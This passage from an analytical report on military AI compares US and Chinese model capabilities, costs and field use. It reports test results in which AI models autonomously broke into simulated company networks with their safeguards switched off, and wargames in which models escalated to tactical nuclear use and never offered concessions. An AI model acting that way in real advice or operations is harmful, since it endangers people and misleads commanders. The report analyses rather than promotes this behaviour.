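The results for small models matter most for units that lose their connection. Li and colleagues used a gaming laptop to represent what such a unit could carry. They also compressed the small models by storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16, which makes a model smaller and faster but less precise. Compression cut legal compliance by more than half, and the compressed models still took 17 to 20 seconds on average to reach a decision. Fewer than 15% of their decisions met the researchers' five-second limit.

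The test probably understates what field devices can do. The small models had only three or four billion parameters, and two of them date from 2024. The laptop had 16 gigabytes of graphics memory, enough to run a 20-billion-parameter model compressed to 4 bits, which would need about 10 gigabytes. The five-second limit is sensible for shooting down a missile but too short for deciding how to approach a village.

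All three judges were also among the nine models tested, so each helped grade its own answers. There was again no human comparison, so Claude's 92% could be better or worse than a trained officer's record. Models that reasoned step by step before answering broke the law less often, but reasoning takes time, which is a drawback when a unit needs a quick answer.

### Breaking into computer networks

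Cyber operations provide the clearest evidence that a newer model can do something its predecessor could not. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published in December 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reports results on the institute's hardest simulated company network. The two OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never succeeded. An attack by GPT-6.2 Astra typically cost $168.

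The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. The test therefore doesn't show that a model could defeat an alert military opponent. But the institute had hardened the network and left no deliberate way in, and both models did original security research to break into it.

The National Security Agency has used Anthropic's Mythos for this kind of work, but it has not said publicly how well the model did.

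The argument for having the best model looks strong for this kind of work, because models went from never succeeding to always succeeding in one generation. A force that got the newer model six months after its rival could be unable to break into some networks that its rival could already enter, and slower to find flaws in its own networks. But finding a flaw protects a network only if someone repairs it.

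### Simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have also studied how models behave when they play national leaders. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) tested five models as the governments of fictional countries. All five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with national security experts in a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but could be more aggressive and differed on particular actions. Developers have since replaced all of these models several times.

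Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a newer test in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In about 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare. Threats more often led the opponent to escalate than to back down, and no model chose to give way, although some reduced the level of violence.

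The 95% figure is not an estimate of what would happen in a real crisis, because the models faced no real consequences and a game's designer decides which moves are available and what penalty each one carries. No people played the same games, so the result can't show that models are more willing than human leaders to use nuclear weapons.

The finding that no model gave way is more relevant to military staffs, who would probably use a model for advice long before letting it make decisions. If a model rarely proposes concessions, its list of options may look complete to a commander but omit the one that would end the crisis. MA-Bench found similar omissions in ordinary planning.

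### Where there is a gain and where there is only speed

So far, published tests show better results from AI in two kinds of military work: breaking into computer networks, and writing options for a well-defined tactical problem when people are rushed or outside their specialty. In the tactical tests, careful data preparation contributed a great deal, and some of the tools may not have been foundation models.

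The evidence on targeting shows only that foundation models make it faster. The strike on Minab suggests that speed can make accuracy worse when staff treat it as a reason to check less. Models can also draft a mission analysis far faster than a staff can, but the final plan improves only if someone finds what the draft left out. Tests of small models on field devices and of models giving advice in a nuclear crisis have found reasons for caution and no evidence of a benefit.

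## How far Chinese models trail American ones

Published estimates of the gap between the best American and Chinese models range from a 3% difference in scores to a lag of nine months. The percentage compares scores on the same day, while the lag is the time since American models were as good as Chinese ones are now. Both depend on the tasks that testers choose, because Chinese models nearly match American ones at some kinds of work and fall far behind at others.

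### How CAISI arrived at eight months

The most detailed measurements come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, on nine benchmarks covering cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI (2026) concluded that the model lagged the frontier by about eight months. The strongest American model in the comparison was OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

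| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve difficult hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another programming language | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Solve abstract reasoning puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix reported faults in real software | 81% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Solve olympiad and research-level science problems | 79% | 74% |
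| GPQA-Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% |
| Three mathematics competitions | Solve advanced school problems | 96–100% | 96–97% |

An average of these percentages would say little. Both models are close to the maximum in mathematics, so a better model has no room to show that it is better. CAISI instead borrowed a method from exam research, item response theory, which treats each model as a student and each task as a question. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ:

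chance of success = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI fitted the abilities and difficulties to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving each domain equal weight.

It then put ability on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of success were about 14 times DeepSeek V4's (10^(460/400)).

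Take a task that GPT-5.5 solves 80% of the time. Its odds are 4 to 1. DeepSeek's odds are 4 ÷ 14, or about 0.28 to 1, which is a 22% chance of success. The same 460 points look very different on easier and harder tasks:

| GPT-5.5 succeeds | DeepSeek V4 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 99% | 88% |
| 95% | 57% |
| 80% | 22% |
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | under 1% |

On PortBench, however, the odds differ by a factor of only about 4.5. One reason is that most benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks. If both models solved half the tasks every time, and GPT-5.5 solved the other half 80% of the time, GPT-5.5 would score 90% and DeepSeek V4 61%, and the odds would seem to differ by a factor of only about six. Another reason is that a single number oversimplifies ability. DeepSeek V4 is nearly level in mathematics but far behind in hacking.

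To convert points into months, CAISI plotted each country's best models by release date and checked when American models had reached DeepSeek's level. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, roughly eight months earlier. Over those months the top American score rose by about 460 points, or about 55 a month. The statistical margin on each score is 28 points, about half a month of progress, so the choice of benchmarks matters much more than random error.

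In July CAISI repeated the exercise with GLM-5.2, a new open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) put it level with GPT-5.2 from December 2025, which makes it about six months behind.

### What a gap of 3% means

The smallest published estimates of the gap are given as percentages. Stanford University's AI Index put the American lead at 2.7% in April 2026. This is the difference between the ratings of the best American and best Chinese models on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models. Press accounts give the ratings as 1,503 for the American model and 1,464 for the Chinese one.

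Arena's ratings work like chess ratings. If d is the difference between two models' ratings, the higher-rated model should win this share of their comparisons:

share of wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With a 39-point gap, voters would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the models were equally good.

The 2.7% gap is meaningless because Arena's rating scale has no true zero. Arena could add 1,000 points to every rating without changing any prediction, and the gap would fall to 1.6%. Subtracting 1,000 points would raise it to 8.4%. Calculated the same way, CAISI's 460-point gap would be 57.5%, which is no more informative.

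The 56% is a real result about which answers people like, but two models can write equally pleasant replies to everyday questions even if only one of them can navigate a hostile computer network.

Bloomberg Intelligence measures the gap with LiveBench, which ranks language models by their scores on a set of tests. It put the gap at 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October its figure was 3%. These percentages depend on how hard the questions are. CAISI's estimate of the gap implies that DeepSeek would score about 12% lower than GPT-5.5 on tasks that GPT-5.5 solves 99% of the time, and 72% lower on tasks that it solves 80% of the time. A shrinking percentage may mean that Chinese models are catching up, or that the questions have become too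 easy to separate the models.

The measured gap between Chinese and American models can vary widely by task. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 81 on a test of command-line work, about 5% below the 85 scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, according to Exame's *Modelos chineses reduzem distância para os EUA ao menor nível histórico* (2026). On long programming tasks, GLM-5.2 scored 13, half of Opus 4.8's 26.

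The scale used to compare models can also change. Artificial Analysis combines many tests into one index. After Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August, it and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 each scored 60 on the index, and Claude Opus 5 scored 63, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Artificial Analysis then changed its method. In late November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

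Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 13 points lower than Kimi K3, even though it is an improved version of that model. Much of the apparent rise in the Chinese shortfall between the two dates, from 5% to 28%, came from the new method. Some of the rise is probably real, because Fable 5.2 is also a newer and stronger model than Opus 5. The November scores are still the best recent evidence on the general gap, since they put both countries' latest models on one scale, and they make it hard to believe that the gap is now 3% in any useful sense.

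### Counting backwards and counting forwards

Measuring the lag in months avoids the problem of the arbitrary zero, but the result depends on the counting method. Epoch AI's index, like CAISI's score, estimates a model's ability from many benchmarks. For each day since 2023, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model released by then and counts how long ago the leading American model last scored the same or worse, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag has averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had beaten o3, which OpenAI released that April.

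Epoch AI's closest figure for the gap in 2026 is that open-weight models trail closed ones by four months. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed, so Chinese models trail American ones by about the same amount.

CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap and Epoch AI's estimate of four months both describe the spring of 2026. Part of the difference comes from the choice of benchmarks, and part may come from the uneven timing of model releases. Epoch AI's scores show how much release timing can affect the estimate. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it was released on 20 April. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November. By Epoch AI's rule, Kimi K2.6 was five months behind, because Gemini 3 Pro had exceeded its score in November. Counted from the release of GPT-5, which it narrowly beat, Kimi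 K2.6 was more than eight months behind.

The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.6 is 148 to 159, which is wider than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A change of a month or two in the estimated lag therefore means little.

One way to soften the jumps is to report both counts. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), did this for Kimi K3 the day after its launch in July. Kimi K3 trailed by 1.2 to 1.6 months on Artificial Analysis's index and by 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch AI's, using a preliminary estimate of its score. Artificial Analysis's index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short programming problems, at which Chinese models are strong, while Epoch AI's accounts for how difficult each benchmark is. Kimi K3 did poorly on Epoch AI's hard mathematics problems, where it was still behind a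 seven-month-old version of GPT-5.2.

All these lags look backwards, and they have an odd property. If GPT-5.5 had been twice as good, DeepSeek V4 would still have been eight months behind, because GPT-5 would still have been its nearest match. A backward lag therefore misses a sudden American advance. A forward lag asks how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level:

backward lag = gap in points ÷ American points per month

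forward lag = gap in points ÷ Chinese points per month

With a gap of 460 points and American models improving by 55 points a month, the backward lag is a little over eight months. If Chinese models improved by only 40 points a month, they would need eleven and a half months to reach GPT-5.5's level. The two lags are equal only when both countries' models improve at the same pace.

If the Chinese trend continues, it will reach the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, according to scaling01's calculation. That would be a forward lag of 11 months from the model's announcement, with a likely range from under nine months to over 14, even though Kimi K3's backward lag was about five months. The forward lag is often more relevant to a general because it is the time before an opponent can have what American forces could have today, but it is harder to know because it is a forecast.

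### Wide in hacking, narrow in mission analysis

In the same week, Kimi K3 appeared to match American models on some tests and trail far behind them on others. It topped Arena's programming leaderboard within hours of its 16 July launch, the first Chinese model to do so, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. On 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose, it beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. As scaling01 pointed out, 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks and none tested hacking.

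The British and American government institutes jointly had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines called The Last Ones (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The attack has 32 steps and takes a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the most capable American models reached 28.5. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models finished it in six and seven.

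A second test, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The most serious thing an attacker can do with such a flaw is run any code they like on the target. Kimi K3 managed this with none of the 41 flaws, while the strongest American models managed it with 20 on average. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would get less help with hacking than these scores suggest.

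Long tasks magnify small differences in reliability. Suppose the 32 steps of the network attack were equally hard and a model had to succeed at all of them. A model that finishes 10% of attempts would succeed at about 93% of single steps, because 0.93 multiplied by itself 32 times is about 0.1. A model that finishes 65% of attempts would succeed at nearly 99%, so the two would look almost alike on a single step. Real steps vary in difficulty, but this effect is probably a large part of why Chinese models do well in short comparisons and badly in long operations.

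A wide gap in scores doesn't always mean a long lag, though. In July, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 solved 39% of its difficult hacking challenges, while GPT-5.5 solved 71%. But CAISI also rated GLM-5.2 equal in cyber ability to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, which put the Chinese model only four months behind. The gap in scores was so wide because American models had improved quickly at hacking in those four months.

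Other measurements of cyber ability give similar results. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in July that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on tests of single skills and Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on simulated networks, a lag of four to seven months. AISI gives the network result less weight because it comes from fewer scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. AISI also cannot tell whether the models failed because they lacked hacking skill or because they lost track of a long plan.

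Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, did no better on this measure. It trailed the best closed models by six to seven months, according to Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Ahmed presents Epoch AI's comparison of GLM-5.3 with Claude Opus 5.5 as a measure of the general gap, but it covers only cyber.

The results for mission analysis are almost the opposite. On MA-Bench, which is built from fictional crises, GLM-5.3 scored 0.505, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.514 and the best model, Muse Spark 1.3, scored 0.574. The margin of error is about 0.08 either way, so the test cannot distinguish GLM-5.3 from Claude and can barely distinguish it from Muse Spark. It could easily miss an American lead of several hundredths.

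Chinese and American models have been close in mathematics for longer. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, scored 93% on one school mathematics competition, slightly above GPT-5, according to CAISI. On a set of hacking problems, it scored 40% to GPT-5's 73.5%. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. When the leading models are two or three points apart on a test, the wording of the instructions can change which one is ahead.

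Chinese models may have caught up with American ones on short programming tasks and school mathematics but still be far behind at breaking into networks. Armed forces want models for some tasks where the gap is small and some where it is large. A staff officer who wants a document summarised would probably notice little difference between the two countries' models, but a cyber unit would notice a large one.

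### Objections to CAISI's private tests

The widest gaps in CAISI's April results come from three benchmarks, two of which outsiders cannot inspect. PortBench is CAISI's own unpublished test, and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles come from a set that the ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the benchmark, shares with only a few organisations. DeepSeek's report, which uses benchmarks the company selected, put the model about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. That lag is six months shorter than the US government's estimate.

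CAISI also works for a government that wants to be seen as leading in AI. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to evaluate Chinese models. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, it placed near the top of its announcement a remark by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that the report was "clear that American AI dominates". The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and notes that CAISI's chart shows a widening gap while Artificial Analysis's index shows a roughly constant one.

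CAISI took several precautions against this kind of criticism. It says it committed to its list of benchmarks in advance. It ran DeepSeek V4 on its own servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and checked that it could reproduce the company's score on one public test. It gave all models the same budget on long tasks. These steps make cherry-picking and technical mistakes less likely, but they do not let an outsider check whether the hidden tasks happen to suit American models.

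However, there is a good reason to keep tests private. Published questions, sometimes with their answers, can end up in a model's training data, and a developer can tune a model towards a well-known test without meaning to. Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found that Chinese models were four to six months behind American ones on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private tests. In the Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*, he says Chinese laboratories seem to "teach to the test", possibly without knowing it.

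This supports CAISI on the main point, and so does ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, on which Kimi K3 did much worse than American models. CAISI has also reported findings unfavorable to the United States, such as its judgment that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release. The private results are probably the better guide to military use, because most of the problems a staff or a cyber unit faces have never appeared on the web. But the estimated size of the gap would be more convincing if a body outside the US government had access to PortBench and got the same result.

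*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from the consultancy SemiAnalysis, argues that a single fixed set of benchmarks is misleading when used to compare models of different ages. If a test is so old that all the new models pass it, or so new that all the old models fail it, it cannot show which of those models are better. CAISI and Epoch AI partly address this by estimating each task's difficulty and linking older and newer tests on one scale, though the link is weakest where few models have taken both.

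### Whether the gap is closing

Most measurements show the lag shrinking until the summer of 2026. AISI found that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind on cyber, compared with four to seven months in July 2026. CAISI's estimate of the overall lag fell from eight months for DeepSeek V4 to six for GLM-5.2. In September, Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, estimated that Chinese open-weight models were four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

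The size of the gap this autumn is less clear. According to The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot said its October model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, solved 65.7% of the tasks on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. A month later, Artificial Analysis's index put the same model 18 points behind Fable 5.2. The nine-month figure in the headline of Ahmed's November article is a projection of how far Chinese models may fall behind, and nobody has measured a general lag of that length this autumn.

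Unreleased models make the gap harder to measure. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. scaling01 suspects that the apparent Chinese catch-up in July came largely from OpenAI and Anthropic holding back their strongest models. Chinese companies also hold models back, but for less time. Z.ai kept GLM-5.3's parameters private for two weeks while security specialists tested the model. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it had also put a smaller version on public platforms under the name Ox Alpha, which became popular with users who didn't know who had made it.

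A simple correction would be:

true lag = published lag + time American companies hold models back − time Chinese companies do

If the published lag is six months, adding the two months that ChinaTalk allows for unreleased American models and subtracting two weeks for unreleased Chinese ones gives a true lag of seven and a half months. If one Chinese laboratory had secretly held a model for four months instead of two weeks, the true lag would be four months. The American correction is fairly easy to estimate, because the companies sometimes publish the dates when their staff first used a model, but the Chinese correction is a guess.

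An unreleased model helps the American military only if the military can use it. The National Security Agency has worked with Mythos, so the longer lag is probably the right measure for some units. For a headquarters that relies on GenAI.mil, even the public release date is too early a starting point for measuring the lag.

The remaining uncertainty about the capability lag is large enough to change the conclusion about adoption. In the earlier example of fielding delays, American units are ahead of Chinese ones if the lag is eight months but behind them if it is four, and general measurements from 2026 support either number.

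### What the same work costs

A model that trails by six months can still be the better choice for a force for which price matters or chips are scarce. CAISI looked for an American model similar to DeepSeek V4 in ability and price and found only one, GPT-5.4 mini, which scored 749 to DeepSeek's 800. It then compared the end-to-end cost of the two models on tasks that both had solved. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

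The range is so wide because developers charge separately for what a model reads and what it writes, and much less for text that it has read before. In April the prices per million tokens (pieces of words) were these:

| Per million tokens | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New text read | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Text read again | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Text written | $3.48 | $4.50 |

If a model reads 100,000 new tokens and writes 20,000, the job costs about 24 cents with DeepSeek and 17 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. An agent that works for hours mostly rereads tokens it has already processed. If it rereads a million tokens and writes 20,000, the job costs about 8 cents with DeepSeek and 17 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek's cost advantage is therefore greatest in long agent work, which is also where its ability is furthest behind.

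The comparison had gone the other way seven months earlier, in September 2025, when CAISI found that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. Prices change even faster than models' abilities, and a company can temporarily sell below cost to win customers.

The price difference is larger against the strongest American models. On Artificial Analysis's index in August, an average task cost $0.68 with GLM-5.3, $0.84 with Kimi K3 and $2.34 with Claude Opus 5, which scored three points more. According to Hindustan Times, GLM-5.2 cost less than a tenth as much as Claude Fable 5, though Fable 5 was about 17% better on the same benchmarks.

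Low cost can make up for some lack of ability when a user can try again. Kimi K3 finished the simulated network attack once in ten attempts. If each attempt were independent and had a 10% chance of success, ten attempts would give it a 65% chance of at least one success, about the same as a single attempt by the best American models. One success in ten is weak evidence of the true rate, and a defender who noticed the first failures would make later attempts harder. Repetition also helps little when a model almost never succeeds. Kimi K3 did not gain full control through any of the 41 browser flaws, and cheaper attempts would probably not have changed that.

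## Whether China is the only country that can compete with the United States

Nearly every measurement of the American lead compares American models with Chinese ones, as if no other country mattered. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, stated that assumption in June 2025, when he called China the biggest competitor and said there was "no other nation that can really compete with us" in the building blocks of AI, such as talent, chips and power generation, according to MeriTalk.

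### What official documents claim

Official documents are more cautious than Sacks. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress set up to advise it, wrote in 2021 that China "possesses the might, talent, and ambition to surpass the United States" as the leader in AI within a decade. But the commission did not call China the only competitor. Its *Final Report* names both Russia and China as sources of cyber attacks and disinformation, and warns that cheap commercial AI will reach rogue states and terrorists.

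The word "only" comes from the White House's *National Security Strategy* (2022), in which the Biden administration called China "the only competitor" that both wanted to remake the international order and was gaining the economic, diplomatic, military and technological means to do so. Asia Society quotes this sentence beside one from the 2017 strategy, in which the first Trump administration accused both China and Russia of wanting a world opposed to American values. The Biden administration narrowed the list to one country, but its claim was about world order. It published the strategy seven weeks before ChatGPT came out, and technology was only one of the four kinds of power it mentioned.

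In their annual threat assessment of March 2026, US intelligence agencies called China "the most capable competitor" in AI and wrote that "other global powers' robust progress in AI" was challenging American advantages, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). Calling China the most capable competitor is a weaker claim than calling it the only one, because others may be close behind. The plural "powers" suggests that the agencies did not mean China was the only competitor.

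Whether Sacks is right depends on what "compete" means. A country might compete by training models near the frontier, by having models from any source that are good enough for military work, or by using such models widely in its forces. The evidence for each is quite different.

### Training models near the frontier

The highest-scoring model on Epoch AI's index has been American since 2023, and no Chinese model has ever led. China therefore counts as a competitor only if competing means staying within reach of the leader. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, and the gap was widest in May 2024, at 14 months. Another country that stayed within 14 months of the leader would have as strong a claim to be a competitor as China had then.

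Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's Gemini models as both American and British because the laboratory has its headquarters in London. When Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025, it scored about 154 on the index, more than any earlier model in Epoch AI's data. Britain therefore has some of the people who can build a frontier model. But an American company owns the laboratory, and the British government could not simply order it to work for British forces.

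Counts of notable models give a rough picture of who else is competing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 50 from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong.

These numbers are incomplete because Epoch AI does not try to list every model. Its staff choose models by hand for advancing the state of the art, for historical significance or for high citation rates. The count is also a poor measure of quality. LG made four of South Korea's five models, which gives it as many as DeepSeek. Britain's single model is hard to reconcile with Google's 12, unless the index treats nearly all of DeepMind's work as American.

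The United States and China are further ahead in computing power, which is harder to accumulate than a few good papers. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites a finding by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that the two countries control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI. The think tank also found that all fifty of the top-ranked foundation models came from these countries, so South Korea's five notable models evidently did not make that list.

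The world had computing capacity equal to 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. If the United States and China have 90% of that, all other countries together have about 1.7 million. Colossus 2, a single site of Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, has some 550,000 newer chips. If each does the work of two H100s, the site equals 1.1 million H100s, or nearly two thirds of what those other countries have. This somewhat overstates the site's share, because its figure is from 2026 and the world total is from 2025.

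| Country | Notable models, 2025 | Main effort | Main dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 5 | LG's models; most AI patents per person in the world | No model in the global top fifty |
| France | 1 | Mistral's models; European data centres | Imported chips |
| Britain | 1 | Google DeepMind's laboratory | American owner |
| Canada | 1 | Plentiful energy and minerals | Few models |
| Japan | Not in the chart | Domestic models and computing power as a fallback | Global supply chains |
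| United Arab Emirates | Not in the chart | About $148 billion deployed since 2024; Falcon models | American chips and export conditions |
| Saudi Arabia | Not in the chart | Over $100 billion planned, for 2,200 megawatts of data centres | American technology rules |

Stanford HAI's chart covers selected places, so a country that it leaves out may still have made a model.

The Gulf states have the money and electricity to build large AI data centres. The UAE has an agreement with the United States for a five-gigawatt campus, equal to about a sixth of the world's AI data centre capacity in 2025. In return, it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. It could host a great deal of computing power but have little freedom to use it against American wishes.

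### Mistral and Europe's data centres

The strongest competitor outside the United States and China is probably Mistral, a French company. Its Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, scored 134.9 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's o3, released three weeks earlier, scored 146.8, and DeepSeek's R1, released that January, scored 139.3. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024 had scored 134.1, so Mistral's model was at least six months behind the American frontier. A six-month lag would be close to China's average, but the true lag could be much longer, because Epoch AI's range for Mistral's score goes down to 125, roughly the level of GPT-4 in March 2023.

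Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested a later version, Mistral Medium 3.5, on mission analysis. It got 41% of the items right and scored 0.338, which put it 18th of 20 models. The best American model scored 0.574 and the best Chinese one 0.505. But Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.340 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0.359, so the differences among these three models are within the margin of error of about 0.09. One low score does not show that Google or Mistral is unable to compete.

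Europe's plans for computing power are large by its own standards. In November 2026, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen told EU leaders that Europe plans to build seven "gigafactories", or large AI computing centres, at a cost of about €30 billion, Xinhua reported. An earlier plan had four or five, each with about 100,000 chips. Stanford HAI estimates that European governments signed only about $3.7 billion in AI contracts between 2013 and 2024, including $1.6 billion in Britain.

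If the seven centres keep to 100,000 chips each, Europe will get 700,000 chips, somewhat more than SpaceXAI already has at Colossus 2, but split between seven sites. The price is plausible, since Woodward and Rogoyski put the capital cost of a 100,000-chip cluster at $3–5 billion, or $21–35 billion for seven. They add that European industry pays about twice the American price for electricity.

Global computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Two more years at that pace would bring it to the equivalent of about 186 million H100s. If the seven gigafactories' 700,000 chips were each worth two H100s, they would supply less than 1% of that, and even chips several times as powerful would supply only a few per cent. In late November the EU's envoy for industrial AI proposed raising Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15% by 2030. Private data centres also count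 towards that share, but the gigafactories alone would fall far short of it.

### What it costs to be a year behind

A country does not need to match American spending to stay within reach, because copying an old level of ability gets cheaper quickly. Woodward and Rogoyski cite two trends. The cost of training a frontier model has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. Meanwhile, better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, which cuts it by a factor of about 2.8 in a year. So:

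cost now of matching last year's frontier model = cost of this year's ÷ (3.5 × 2.8) ≈ one tenth

If this year's frontier model costs $1 billion to train, a competent laboratory could match last year's for about $100 million and the previous year's for about $10 million. Better chips would lower the cost further. A dozen countries could afford that, and a one-year lag is within the range of China's own.

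The calculation leaves out most of what makes the work hard. It covers only the final training run, but a laboratory also pays for failed experiments and for researchers who can earn very high salaries elsewhere. It also assumes that the follower knows the better methods, although American companies now publish little about theirs. Chinese companies have had plenty of engineers and a large home market. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no state outside the United States and China is on a credible path to independent frontier capability, and the record since 2023 supports them. But the obstacle seems to be a lack of organisation and talent at least as much as a lack of money, and a country could overcome it faster than it could build a navy.

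### Getting models that are good enough

Sacks's claim is much weaker if competing means having a model that does the military job. A country can get one without training it, by buying access to an American model or downloading an open-weight one. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, performed about as well as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra on mission analysis. Any army with suitable computers could therefore get help of similar quality with this kind of staff work. Open-weight models are less useful for hacking, although Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, up from 24% for the previous best open-weight model. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that much defensive work, such as sorting through logs and prioritizing repairs, does not need a frontier model. A country that relied on open-weight models could probably defend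 its networks fairly well against ordinary attackers, while remaining behind in offensive hacking.

By one estimate, running capable open-weight or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure would cost a country from tens of millions of dollars to the low hundreds of millions. Adapting a model to a national language or a special field costs less than ten million. A downloaded frontier-class model needs so much memory that it is practical for a headquarters but not for a patrol. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each, nearly ninety times the memory of the gaming laptop used in WARBENCH.

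Buying American models is easier, but the US government can cut off access to them. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could use its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not quickly sort its customers by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. Allied governments lost access without warning. Two weeks later the department exempted some trusted partners from the rule for Mythos, and foreign customers got Fable back on 1 July, with tighter safeguards. An allied headquarters that relied on Fable for planning would have been without it for nearly three weeks.

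In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) argues that open-weight models solve this problem because a government that holds the weights controls the capability, and no supplier can take it away. He also claims that open models have reached the frontier. That is wrong on most measurements, but his point about control doesn't depend on it. A small country may well be better off with a model that is six months behind and always available than with a better one that Washington can switch off.

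### Getting them into wide use

The United States leads in training frontier models but ranks 24th in how widely people use AI, so the two are only loosely connected. In the United Arab Emirates, 54% of people use generative AI, nearly twice the American share, according to Fudan University's *From Technology Race to Multidimensional Game* (2026). These figures cover the general public, and nobody has published comparable ones for armed forces.

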